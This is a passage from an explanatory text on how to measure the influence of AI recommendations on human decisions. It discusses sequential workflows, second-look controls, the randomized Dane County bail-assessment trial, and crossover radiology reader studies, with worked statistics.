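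Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before comparing its analysis with their answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers had influenced the analysis anyway. So the two groups may have received different advice. Software that generates its recommendation before it receives the person's answer would avoid this problem.

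Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, suggest why the order might matter more for some tools than others. Older studies of software that marks suspicious areas found similar results whether radiologists saw the marks together with the images or only after reading the images themselves (the sequential workflow). A radiologist can add a marked area to her list at either point. But software that offers a diagnosis may contradict an opinion she has already formed, and she has to withdraw that opinion to accept the advice. In their study of breast ultrasound, three radiologists improved significantly only when they saw the AI's diagnosis together with the images. This is weak support for the idea, because all three used the sequential workflow first and had more practice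 with the AI by the time they used the other.

Medical results differ on whether it is better to show the AI first. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their counts improved more when they used the AI as a final quality check than when they had it from the start, though many preferred having it from the start.

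Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of influence, because following wrong advice makes people less accurate. Studies by Fogliato and colleagues and by Agudo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Both suggest that advice has less influence when people answer before seeing it, though the evidence from Agudo and colleagues is slight. Tejeda and colleagues, however, found broadly similar patterns of switching in the two workflows. An estimate from a sequential workflow is therefore more likely to understate than overstate influence in a concurrent one, but there is no standard correction.

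Weaker influence may have causes other than stubbornness. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products from their descriptions, then rate them again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and after seeing the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary changed ratings more when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

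In both orders, people committed to a rating before seeing the summary, so commitment can't fully explain the difference. Those who had already read the reviews may have had less to learn from a summary of them. Similarly, a radiologist who has studied a film thoroughly may have good reason to give less weight to an AI's opinion of it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its comparison of two workflows. They differed in the order of information, the initial commitment, the chance to revise and the feedback people received, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

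### Second thoughts without advice

People sometimes change their answers on a second look even without advice, because they notice something they missed, correct a slip or waver between two options. In a sequential workflow, everyone gets a second look just as the advice appears, so changes they would have made anyway can be mistaken for the AI's influence.

The problem is worst when there are only two possible answers. If a radiologist's first answer differs from the AI's, she can only change it to the AI's answer, whatever her reason. The AI's correct advice will then seem to have fixed some mistakes she would have caught by herself.

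The remedy is a control group that reconsiders each case without seeing a recommendation. Its members record a first answer, spend as long reconsidering the case as the advised group does, and then answer again. The software still computes a recommendation for each case so researchers can tell which first answers differed from it.

Suppose each group has 100 cases in which the first answer differs from the AI's. The advised group switches to the AI's answer in 30 cases, and the control group, which doesn't see the AI's answer, switches to it in 12. The influence of the advice is then 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points. The same subtraction works for relative AI reliance. If advised people correct 40% of their mistakes when the AI is right, and the control group corrects 15% of its mistakes in comparable cases, the advice accounts for 25 percentage points.

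Agudo and colleagues gave both groups two chances to answer so that the groups would be comparable. But everyone had seen the AI's assessment by the time they gave their second answer, so the experiment cannot show how much people change their answers just from taking a second look.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those in the advice groups stated a preference, discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and then made a final decision, while the control group decided only once, without advice. Comparing final decisions therefore measures the combined effect of stating a preference, receiving advice and reconsidering the decision. The paper reports that neither kind of advice changed behaviour. If stating a preference makes people stick to it, the design may have hidden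 some influence the conversations would otherwise have had.

Without a control group, researchers can roughly check whether people were merely wavering by looking at cases where the first answer already matched the AI's. People who were merely wavering should change some of those answers too. In the veterinary study, the two-step readers changed 65 of about 1,250 answers that differed from the AI's (5%), but only 5 of about 9,300 that matched (0.05%). Wavering at the same rate in all cases can't explain that difference. The check isn't conclusive, because most of the matching answers were about findings that were plainly absent, and people are more likely to reconsider difficult cases.

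The study by Everett and colleagues allows another rough check. Its baseline without AI was the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group. Those physicians' scores rose by 6.8 points between their first and final answers, and some of that gain could have come from reconsidering the case. But physicians who had the AI from the start did not have to record their own answer first, and they scored 9.8 points above the same baseline. So a second look is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of the AI.

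A second-look control isolates the effect of the advice on people who have already made up their minds. It doesn't remove the effect of commitment, because people in both groups have recorded an answer.

### Where the sequential workflow fits

That is what an organisation needs to know if its staff will use the AI in the same order. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, explains that developers validate most commercial algorithms for use either alongside the radiologist's reading or as a "second reader", switched on after the radiologist has read the scan. The safety net in the German screening study also came after the radiologist's reading. When staff use a tool this way, any reluctance to revise their first answer is part of the influence the organisation wants to measure.

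A second-look control is still useful there because it tests a cheaper alternative. If radiologists catch nearly as many missed cancers when the software only prompts them to look again, the hospital may not need to buy an AI.

Asking for an answer first also lets researchers study when individuals change their minds, which group averages can't show. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which participants' first answers differed from an AI's. For each additional unit of confidence in the first answer, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 0.58 times as high (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). If one person had a 50% chance of switching, someone one unit more confident would have about a 37% chance.

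However, if radiologists normally see a tool's recommendation together with the scan, the answers they give before seeing the recommendation are most useful as a baseline. The decisions compared with that baseline should come from radiologists who see both from the start.

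## Randomizing whether the recommendation is shown

Researchers can learn what people decide without the AI by having the software hide its recommendation on a random selection of cases. This leaves the normal workflow alone, since people decide each case once and don't have to record a first answer. The software computes and stores a recommendation for every case, then randomly chooses whether to show it. Researchers can then estimate the recommendations' average influence by comparing the decisions people made with and without seeing them.

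This design measures the effect of displaying a recommendation, whether or not anyone reads it. If a doctor ignores the panel on her screen half the time, the average effect will be smaller than if she always looked. This average is the right measure for an organisation deciding whether to switch a tool on, because the organisation controls what is on the screen but not what people read.

### The Dane County bail trial

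The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used this design in a working court. At the first hearing after an arrest, a commissioner, acting as judge, either requires cash bail or releases the person on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings of three to seven minutes each, with 20 to 40 people appearing in an afternoon.

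Court staff computed the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The printout listed two risk scores from 1 to 6 (for missing court and for a new crime), a flag for violent crime, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. This rule can stand in for random assignment as long as nobody can steer a case towards an even number. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which came next. The rule was also easy to follow in a busy courtroom, where everyone could see the case number.

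A before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret in Dane County. Around the same time, the county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, made substantial use of citations instead of arrests, and introduced text-message reminders of court dates. In the trial, these reforms applied to both odd and even cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues published their main analysis in the journal PNAS in September 2025. It covers 1,891 cases, around 40% of those in the trial, and counts only each person's first arrest. That restriction makes it more plausible that showing the printout in one case did not affect the decision in another, as the analysis assumes. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these counts:

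| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 510 | 543 |
| Release | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Release | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |

Everything about the average influence on bail decisions follows from these eight numbers (differences in the next table are computed before rounding).

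| | Printout hidden | Printout shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the tool | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | +5.6 points |
| Cash bail, all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |

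The printout made the judge stricter where the tool advised bail and more lenient where it advised release. The shift toward leniency was smaller, but the tool advised release almost twice as often, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall bail rate.

The standard error of the difference in agreement is the square root of 0.699 × 0.301 / 943 + 0.755 × 0.245 / 948, or about 2.0 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 1.6 to 9.7 points. Splitting the cases by recommendation leaves fewer in each comparison. The interval for the increase in bail is about 1 to 16 points. The interval for the decrease, −7.2 to 0.4 points, barely includes zero, so the decrease could be chance.

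Results from the full trial make chance a less likely explanation. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report statistically significant but modest shifts towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 58% were released on a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the difference was offset by a rise in bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%.

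In their interim analysis, Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less between cases when the judge had the printout, a change they call strong. A comparison of average bail rates would not show this change.

It is less clear which part of the printout influenced the judge. Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed hearings behind it. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. So the list of past missed hearings may have caused some of the movement "towards the recommendation". The prosecutor and the public defender also received copies, and Hanson often encouraged them to explain why their own proposals differed. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole printout on the hearing. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, researchers would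 need a third group of cases in which the judge sees only the criminal history, or an experiment that varies the recommendation itself.

An older bail trial found a much larger effect. In the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s, a simple risk tool combined with phone reminders raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Judges there may have released more people partly because they knew that someone would phone the defendants before their hearings. The release rate also started far lower than in Dane County, where the judge released 75% of people when not shown the printout. The Dane County tool would have released only 64%, so following it in every case would have lowered the rate.

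### How many decisions changed

The 5.6-point rise in agreement gives only the minimum share of decisions that the printout changed. In 100 typical cases, the judge disagrees with the tool in 30.1 without the printout and in 24.5 with it. The most decisions would change if the printout led him to switch to the tool's answer in all 30.1 cases and to reject it in 24.5 cases where he would otherwise have agreed. Then 54.6 decisions would change, and agreement would still rise from 69.9% to 75.5%. The printout could therefore have changed anywhere from about 6% to 55% of decisions. Calculating the limits separately for each recommendation and then averaging them helps only slightly, giving a range of 5% to 51%. Enrolling more people would not narrow the range.

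At the upper limit, the judge would be behaving very strangely, reversing every decision on which he disagreed with the tool and a third of those on which they agreed. To rule this out, an analyst needs an assumption about how people respond to advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sets out the possible responses by considering what the person would decide in each case if the tool recommended one option, the other, or nothing. Two possible decisions in three situations make eight patterns, which the paper sorts into four types of response.

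| Response | If the tool recommends release | If it recommends nothing | If it recommends bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | release | release | release |
| | bail | bail | bail |
| Comply | release | either | bail |
| Defy | bail | either | release |
| Change | bail | release | bail |
| | release | bail | release |

A single judge may ignore the tool in one case and comply in the next. Someone who "changes" reacts to the presence of a recommendation, regardless of what is recommended. For example, a judge might read any file that comes with a recommendation more carefully and notice something that reverses his view.

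The trial reveals only one column per case, so it can't show which type of response the judge had. In case 4 of the invented mammograms, the radiologist moved away from advice she already agreed with, which fits both "defy" and "change". Distinguishing the two would require seeing her decision after the opposite advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from what it recommends, which leaves only "ignore" and "comply". They argue that the other responses make sense only if the tool is badly designed, its information is perversely related to the decision-maker's own, or the decision-maker has a reason to work against it. Under this assumption, the Dane County figures become exact, apart from sampling error. The printout changed 5.6% of decisions, and the switch rate was 5.6 / 30.1, or 19%. When the tool advised bail and the judge would otherwise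 have released the defendant, the judge switched in 8.3 / 56.7 = 15% of cases. When it advised release and he would otherwise have required bail, he switched in 3.4 / 14.9 = 23%. Bail recommendations produced the bigger change in percentage points, but the judge may have been more willing to switch to release. The difference between 15% and 23% could easily be chance.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption here, because a judge could reasonably move away from the recommendation. If he reads the history more closely than the recommendation, he could see advice to require bail, notice that the person has not missed a hearing for years, and release someone he would otherwise have held. The true share of changed decisions is therefore probably above 5.6%, but the counts can't be used to determine how far above.

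The same uncertainty applies to whether the printout caused a particular decision. Suppose the tool recommended bail and the judge imposed it. If seeing a recommendation never causes a judge to decide against it, then 43.3 of every 51.6 such decisions would have happened anyway, and the printout caused the other 8.3, or about one in six. Without that assumption, the printout could have caused all of them.

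Even an official's own account may not show whether a recommendation changed the decision. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing at which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash. The official called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He may have been deferring to the tool, or he may have cited it to support a release he would have ordered anyway.

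### Whether the judge made fewer mistakes

To judge whether the influence improved decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were right. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who is later arrested for a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for one if released.

Researchers can count the wrong releases from arrest records, but they cannot count the needless bail decisions because of selective labels. Some people pay bail and go free, but they may behave differently with money at stake than they would have without it.

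Imai and colleagues give the outcomes for people released on a signature bond. Their data are slightly older than those in the PNAS paper.

| | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, arrested for a new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Released, not arrested for a new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Given cash bail, behaviour on release unknown | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

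In the hidden group, the judge's error rate is 22.4% if every bail decision was justified and 47.6% if every one was needless. This range is too wide to be useful, and the other group's is nearly as wide. But the difference between the two groups' error rates doesn't depend on where in those ranges the true rates lie.

The derivation uses three shares of each group: wrong releases (W), good releases (G) and needless bail decisions (B). Everyone who would stay out of trouble on release is in either G or B. Because chance formed the groups, the share of such people should be the same in both:

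1. G(shown) + B(shown) = G(hidden) + B(hidden)
2. B(shown) − B(hidden) = −[G(shown) − G(hidden)]
3. Change in error rate = [W(shown) − W(hidden)] + [B(shown) − B(hidden)] = [W(shown) − W(hidden)] − [G(shown) − G(hidden)]

The last expression includes only people the judge released. If the printout leads him to release more people who stay out of trouble, he must be demanding bail from fewer of them.

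In the counts above, wrong releases changed by 21.31 − 22.38 = −1.07 points and good releases by 53.06 − 52.39 = +0.67 points, so the error rate fell by 1.07 + 0.67 = 1.74 points. The standard error of this change is about 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the characteristics of each case, likewise find no significant change and conclude that the recommendations did not improve the judge's decisions.

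The paper describes its estimates as relatively precise, which seems generous. An error rate can't change by more than the share of decisions that changed. If the printout changed only about 6% of decisions, its effect on accuracy had to lie between −6 and +6 percentage points, even without any arrest data, and the interval rules out almost none of that range. The paper's own calculations suggest that a trial of 2,000 cases has a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and one of 5,000 cases a 62% chance. Part of the problem is that the first line of the derivation holds only on average. The share of people who would stay out of trouble can easily be a couple of percentage points higher in one group of 950 than in the other by chance, and the calculation can't separate that difference from the effect of good judging.

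Researchers can also use the same data to estimate when to show a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the court should provide the printout only for people with high scores and a flag for violence. They estimate that this would improve accuracy by about one percentage point, which is too small a gain to rely on given these margins of error.

#### Effects that bypass the judge

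The derivation also assumes that the printout affects people's later behaviour only through the judge's choice between bail and release. Imai and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an arrested person would not care, and might not even know, whether the judge had a printout.

The arrested person was in the courtroom, and the judge ordinarily mentioned the assessment when he announced his decision. If he forgot, a member of staff often brought it up. Hearing a risk score read out probably doesn't change many people's behaviour over the following months. Supervision after release is a bigger concern. Greiner and colleagues describe how, for people sent to the county's pretrial service, staff generally used the supervision level on the printout in even-numbered cases and their own judgment in odd-numbered ones. Someone released in an even-numbered case could therefore have had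 more or fewer check-ins than if the number had been odd, even if the judge would have made the same bail decision either way.

Suppose that closer supervision in the printout group prevented ten new arrests among released people. Ten wrong releases would become good releases, and the calculation would also subtract ten needless bail decisions that never existed, for a total of 20 fewer errors. The measured error rate would fall by 20 / 948 = 2.1 percentage points, more than the estimated improvement, with no change in the judge's decisions. Nobody knows whether supervision affected the number of new arrests, or in which direction.

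The results on agreement and bail rates don't depend on this assumption, because they involve only what the judge decided.

#### Bail that changes nothing

The definition of a correct decision is also a problem. Imai and colleagues distinguish "preventable" cases, in which a person would commit a new crime only if released, from "risky" ones, in which the person would do so whatever the judge decided. The PNAS analysis counts bail as correct in both, which is an acknowledged limitation. This matters in Dane County, where Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of arrested people from a new crime or a missed hearing and would not change the behavior of the rest. Most bail decisions counted as correct may therefore not have prevented either outcome.

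This would help explain why the full trial found an influence on decisions but none on what happened afterwards. New crimes followed 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of those without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Another likely explanation, according to Danser and colleagues, is that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, but even perfect scores could have achieved little if the decisions they informed had little effect on these outcomes.

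Hanson had expected otherwise. He called the assessment the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. In 2019 he told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or jail time.

### Comparing the judge with the tool alone

The trial had no group in which the tool alone set bail, but the stored recommendations show what the tool would have decided. The tool's accuracy can differ from the judge's only in cases where the two disagree.

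In the group without the printout, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended bail. Arrest records show whether he or the tool was right about each of them. He also required bail from 89 people for whom the tool recommended release, but nobody can tell which decision was right in those cases.

Suppose that 30% of the 195 were arrested again, the same rate as for released people in general. The tool would have been right about 58 of them and wrong about 137, giving it 79 more errors than the judge. The other 89 cases could raise or lower that difference by up to 89. The tool alone would therefore make between 10 fewer and 168 more errors than the judge in 943 cases, which is between 1 percentage point better and 18 points worse. The comparison is clearer for needless bail, because the tool would add 137 such decisions and avoid at most 89, so it would make more of them than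 the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use both groups of cases to narrow the range. They find that the tool alone would require needless bail substantially more often than the judge, with no clear difference in how often each would wrongly release someone. They got a similar result when they gave the same information to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release.

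They conclude in their abstract that replacing the judge with either algorithm would worsen performance. But they estimate that the data favour the judge over the assessment only if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad can't tell from this trial whether the judge or the assessment would do better. Many people would give needless bail that much weight, since it can jail someone who poses no danger, but others would put more weight on the victims of new crimes.

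### The ethics of withholding a recommendation

For two and a half years, half of the eligible defendants in Dane County, those with odd case numbers, went before a judge who did not have a tool that the county had chosen to adopt. If the tool worked, some of them paid bail, or sat in jail because they could not pay it, as a result of their case number.

Nobody knew, however, whether the tool worked. Earlier studies of reforms that included the same assessment had produced conflicting results, and the tool could have harmed people with even numbers instead, by making the judge stricter with some of them. Danser and colleagues found neither the hoped-for benefits nor any harm. Hanson's sincere confidence in the tool strengthens the case for the trial, because without a comparison the county would have had to rely mainly on his opinion.

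This reply is strong only when there is real doubt about whether the recommendations help. A hospital would struggle to justify hiding an alert that good trials had already shown to catch cancers. Researchers should also stop withholding recommendations once they have answered their question, and some questions take longer than others. They can measure the influence on decisions as soon as the decisions are made, but measuring the effects on crime in Dane County took another two years of follow-up.

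The county started providing the assessment in every eligible case four years before the trial's final results arrived. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. Ending random assignment on schedule was reasonable, but by printing the assessment for all of these defendants, the county treated its benefit as settled and lost the unaided decisions that could have shown whether judges were coming to rely on the tool more.

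An organisation in that position could keep hiding the recommendation in a small random share of cases. If a court with 20,000 cases a year hid it in 1,000 of them, and agreement rates were like those in Dane County, the court could estimate the effect on agreement with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is more precise than the published analysis, and judges would still see the recommendation in 95% of cases.

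Another option is to delay the recommendation instead of withholding it. A random half of users answer once before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards. Their first answers supply the baseline for users who see the recommendation from the start, and no case goes without the tool's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment with this structure, in which members of the public predicted whether 1,022 offenders had been arrested again. People who had not yet seen the algorithm's prediction agreed with it in 633 cases (61.9%), and people who saw it from the start agreed in 657 (64.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who know a recommendation is coming may take less care over their first answer, so the baseline may not quite match the decision they would make without AI.

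## Reading the same cases with and without AI

A court that hears thousands of cases can hide the AI's recommendation in half of them. Studies of specialists often have a few dozen readers at most, and readers differ so much in skill that two small groups could score very differently even without AI. Researchers therefore usually compare each reader with herself. In a crossover design, every participant works both with and without AI. If she reads the same cases both times, researchers have an unaided and an aided decision from the same person on every case.

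### How many readers this saves

Suppose skill varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and each score also carries random noise of 5 points. (Chance alone produces about that much noise when someone who gets 80% of films right reads 60 of them.) With N readers in total, the variance of the estimated difference between AI and no AI is:

- for two separate groups, (10² + 5²) / (N/2) + (10² + 5²) / (N/2) = 500 / N;
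- for the same readers in both conditions, (5² + 5²) / N = 50 / N.

A reader's skill affects her scores with and without AI equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. For a standard error of 1 point, they need 500 readers if each works in one condition, but only 50 if each works in both. Each of the 50 reads two sets of films, so the total number of readings falls by a factor of five.

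The calculation assumes that AI helps every reader equally. If its benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 5 points, separate groups need about seven times as many readers instead of ten times as many.

### What the first reading does to the second

The drawback is that readers have already seen the cases when they start the second condition. A radiologist who recognizes a film may repeat her earlier decision. If she first read it with AI, she may also remember the AI's marks, in which case her second reading is not a true D(0).

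Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, tested how well radiologists recognize patients from chest X-rays, typically about a day and a half after a first session. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before, but also 20% of those they had not. Recognition might be better in a repeated-reading study, where readers see the identical image instead of a later X-ray of the same patient. It might also be worse, because these radiologists had only ten X-rays to remember. They correctly recalled the patient's made-up name or place in the first session in only 5 of 396 examinations. The researchers did not test whether the radiologists remembered their diagnoses, which matters more here.

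The usual remedy is a washout, a gap between the two readings that gives readers time to forget the cases. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite experiments in which readers recognized images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, but had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. The median gap in the radiology experiments they reviewed was 14 days. The US FDA's guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends at least four weeks.

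Readers keep what they learned from practice even after a washout. They get used to the study's software and learn roughly how many of its cases are abnormal. They also get tired within a long session. If everyone reads without AI first, the measured effect of the AI includes all of these changes. Researchers can avoid this by having a random half of the readers start with AI. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 3 points and practice adds 4 points in the second session. Readers who get the AI second score 7 points higher with it (3 + 4), and readers who get it first score 1 point lower with it (3 − 4). The average of 7 and −1 is 3, the AI's true effect.

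The cancellation fails if working with the AI changes how people later read without it, an effect called carry-over. Readers who start with AI may learn to check parts of the film where it often finds tumours. If this habit still gives them 2 points of benefit when they read without the AI, their difference becomes 3 − (4 + 2) = −3, and the average of the two groups is 2 instead of 3. A longer washout may not help, because a useful habit can last for years.

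Comparing only the first sessions avoids carry-over, but it turns the study back into a comparison of separate groups. *Evaluating the effectiveness of an innovative sleep technology* reports a crossover trial of a sleep device in which the researchers found signs of carry-over, so they also analysed the first period alone. That analysis supported an improvement in sleep but gave no evidence of one in stress or quality of life. The researchers warn that it could have missed real effects because it is less precise than comparing people with themselves.

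Researchers can rule out memory of a case by using different cases in each condition. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, participants assigned diagnosis codes to ten medical notes by hand and to ten others with an AI tool. The notes in the first period were nearly twice as long as those in the second, but half of the participants used the tool for the long notes and half for the short ones, so the difference in length cancels out between the groups. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a similar study that varied both the order of the conditions and which set of notes came with AI. The drawback of this design is that researchers never see the same person decide the same case with and without AI.

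Another option is to split the cases into two sets and use AI for one set in the first session and for the other in the second. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* used this design with six readers and a month between sessions, and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used it with nine readers and at least four weeks between sessions. Each reader still reads every case with and without AI, and because every session includes both conditions, practice helps both equally.

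None of these remedies deals with the fact that a reader may judge the same film differently the second time, even without AI. These differences average out in a recall rate, but they inflate the share of decisions that seem to have changed because of AI. Researchers therefore need the same person to read some films twice without AI as a control, just as they need a control for second thoughts in a sequential workflow.

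### Three arrangements in one experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) combined several of these approaches in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They paid most of the radiologists $7.50 to $13 per patient through companies that read scans remotely, so large separate groups would have been very expensive.

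The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and lab results), and with both. The AI, a model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each of several abnormalities based only on the X-ray. For each abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to report their own probability. Unless they had ruled the abnormality out, they also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

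The researchers divided the radiologists among three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Radiologists | What each one did | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient once | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with the conditions in random order | Nobody can remember a patient | No paired readings |
| Each patient four times | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Paired readings in varied orders | Relies on the washout |
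| Unaided, then aided | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | Nobody can remember an AI prediction during the unaided reading | Mixes the AI's effect with that of a second look |

The third arrangement also has the problem that readers may commit to their first answer. But because the three arrangements have different weaknesses, similar results from all of them are more convincing than a result from any one. AI predictions brought the radiologists' reported probabilities closer to the AI's by 0.040 (4 percentage points) when the radiologists saw each patient once, and by 0.046 when they read each case without AI and then with it. In the four-session arrangement, the figure ranged from 0.030 to 0.039. The differences between arrangements are no larger than chance would produce.

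To check the washout, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the AI predictions radiologists had seen in the first session still influenced them in the second. In the second session, a radiologist's assessments of patients whose predictions she had already seen were no closer to the AI's than her assessments of other patients, unless she could see the prediction again. Two weeks therefore seems to have been long enough for radiologists to forget the AI's predictions for individual patients.

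This check can't detect habits learned from the AI, which would affect every patient equally. In the four-session arrangement, radiologists' unaided assessments were 0.019 closer to the AI's in the fourth session than in the first, about half the effect of seeing its predictions. They may have learned to read more like the AI, or practice may have made their assessments less erratic. Carry-over can't affect the first condition each radiologist encountered, and when Agarwal and colleagues used only those readings, they again got an effect of 0.040. But the standard error rose from 0.003 to 0.013, partly because this analysis uses only an eighth of the readings. Even in their first condition, radiologists were not entirely new to the AI, because the training had shown everyone its output for 50 example patients.

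The researchers report no evidence that order affected the quality of diagnoses, but they found that radiologists got faster over the sessions. By their estimates, unaided readings took about 80 seconds less per patient in the fourth session than in the first. If AI had always come last, it would have seemed to save more than a minute per patient. The researchers randomized the order and found that AI slowed the radiologists by about 6 seconds per patient, or 4%.

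### More influence, but no better diagnoses

Agarwal and colleagues judged the radiologists against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these abnormalities have no definitive test. A radiologist's error is the absolute difference between the probability she reported and the specialists' verdict, so reporting 30% for a patient without the abnormality is an error of 0.3.

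The AI clearly influenced the radiologists, reducing the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by nearly a fifth. Yet their average error barely changed, rising by 0.003 from 0.226. The standard error was 0.004, so an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4%.

This is surprising because the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with an abnormality from those without. That figure depends on how the correct answer is defined. When the consensus of the other participants was used, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Still, AI did not reduce the average error by more than 0.006 under any of the alternative definitions the researchers tried.

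The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave an abnormality a probability below 20%, and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Agarwal and colleagues also report that radiologists who had been uncertain on their own did better with AI, while those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent did worse.

That second pattern needs more caution, because sorting patients by a noisy unaided reading can create it without any AI. Suppose a radiologist gives a healthy patient a 10% chance of disease on half of her readings and 30% on the other half. Another reading will average 20%, which seems worse if her unaided reading was 10% and she looked confident, but better if it was 30% and she looked uncertain. Sorting patients by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction is the same for both readings.

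### The weight that radiologists gave to the AI

Two of the arrangements recorded the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient with and without AI. Agarwal and colleagues used these pairs to estimate how much weight she gave to its prediction. Their model uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

log(aided odds) = b × log(E) + d × log(unaided odds)

E is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more often the AI gives such a prediction to patients with the abnormality than to patients without it. b is the weight on the AI's evidence, and d is the weight on the radiologist's own assessment. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88.

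Suppose a radiologist would report a probability of 20% on her own, and the AI's prediction has E = 4. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, her odds should rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, they rise only to 4^0.26 × 0.25^0.88 = 0.42, or about 30%. This underweighting of the AI is the first error that Agarwal and colleagues infer, and it is the opposite of automation bias.

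The second error is treating the AI's evidence as independent when it comes from the same X-ray the radiologist read. Her 20% estimate already reflects some of that evidence. Suppose that among patients she rates at 20%, such a prediction is only 1.2 times as common in those with the abnormality as in those without it. Her odds should then rise to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, or a probability of 23%. She overreacts by going to 30%, even though she gives the AI only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

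A radiologist can even change her assessment in the wrong direction after seeing the AI's prediction. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is a reason for suspicion. But a radiologist who is 80% sure of an abnormality might expect a much higher prediction, so 30% should lower her confidence. If she treats the prediction as independent of her own assessment, she becomes more confident instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's evidence pointed one way on its own and the other way when combined with the radiologist's assessment.

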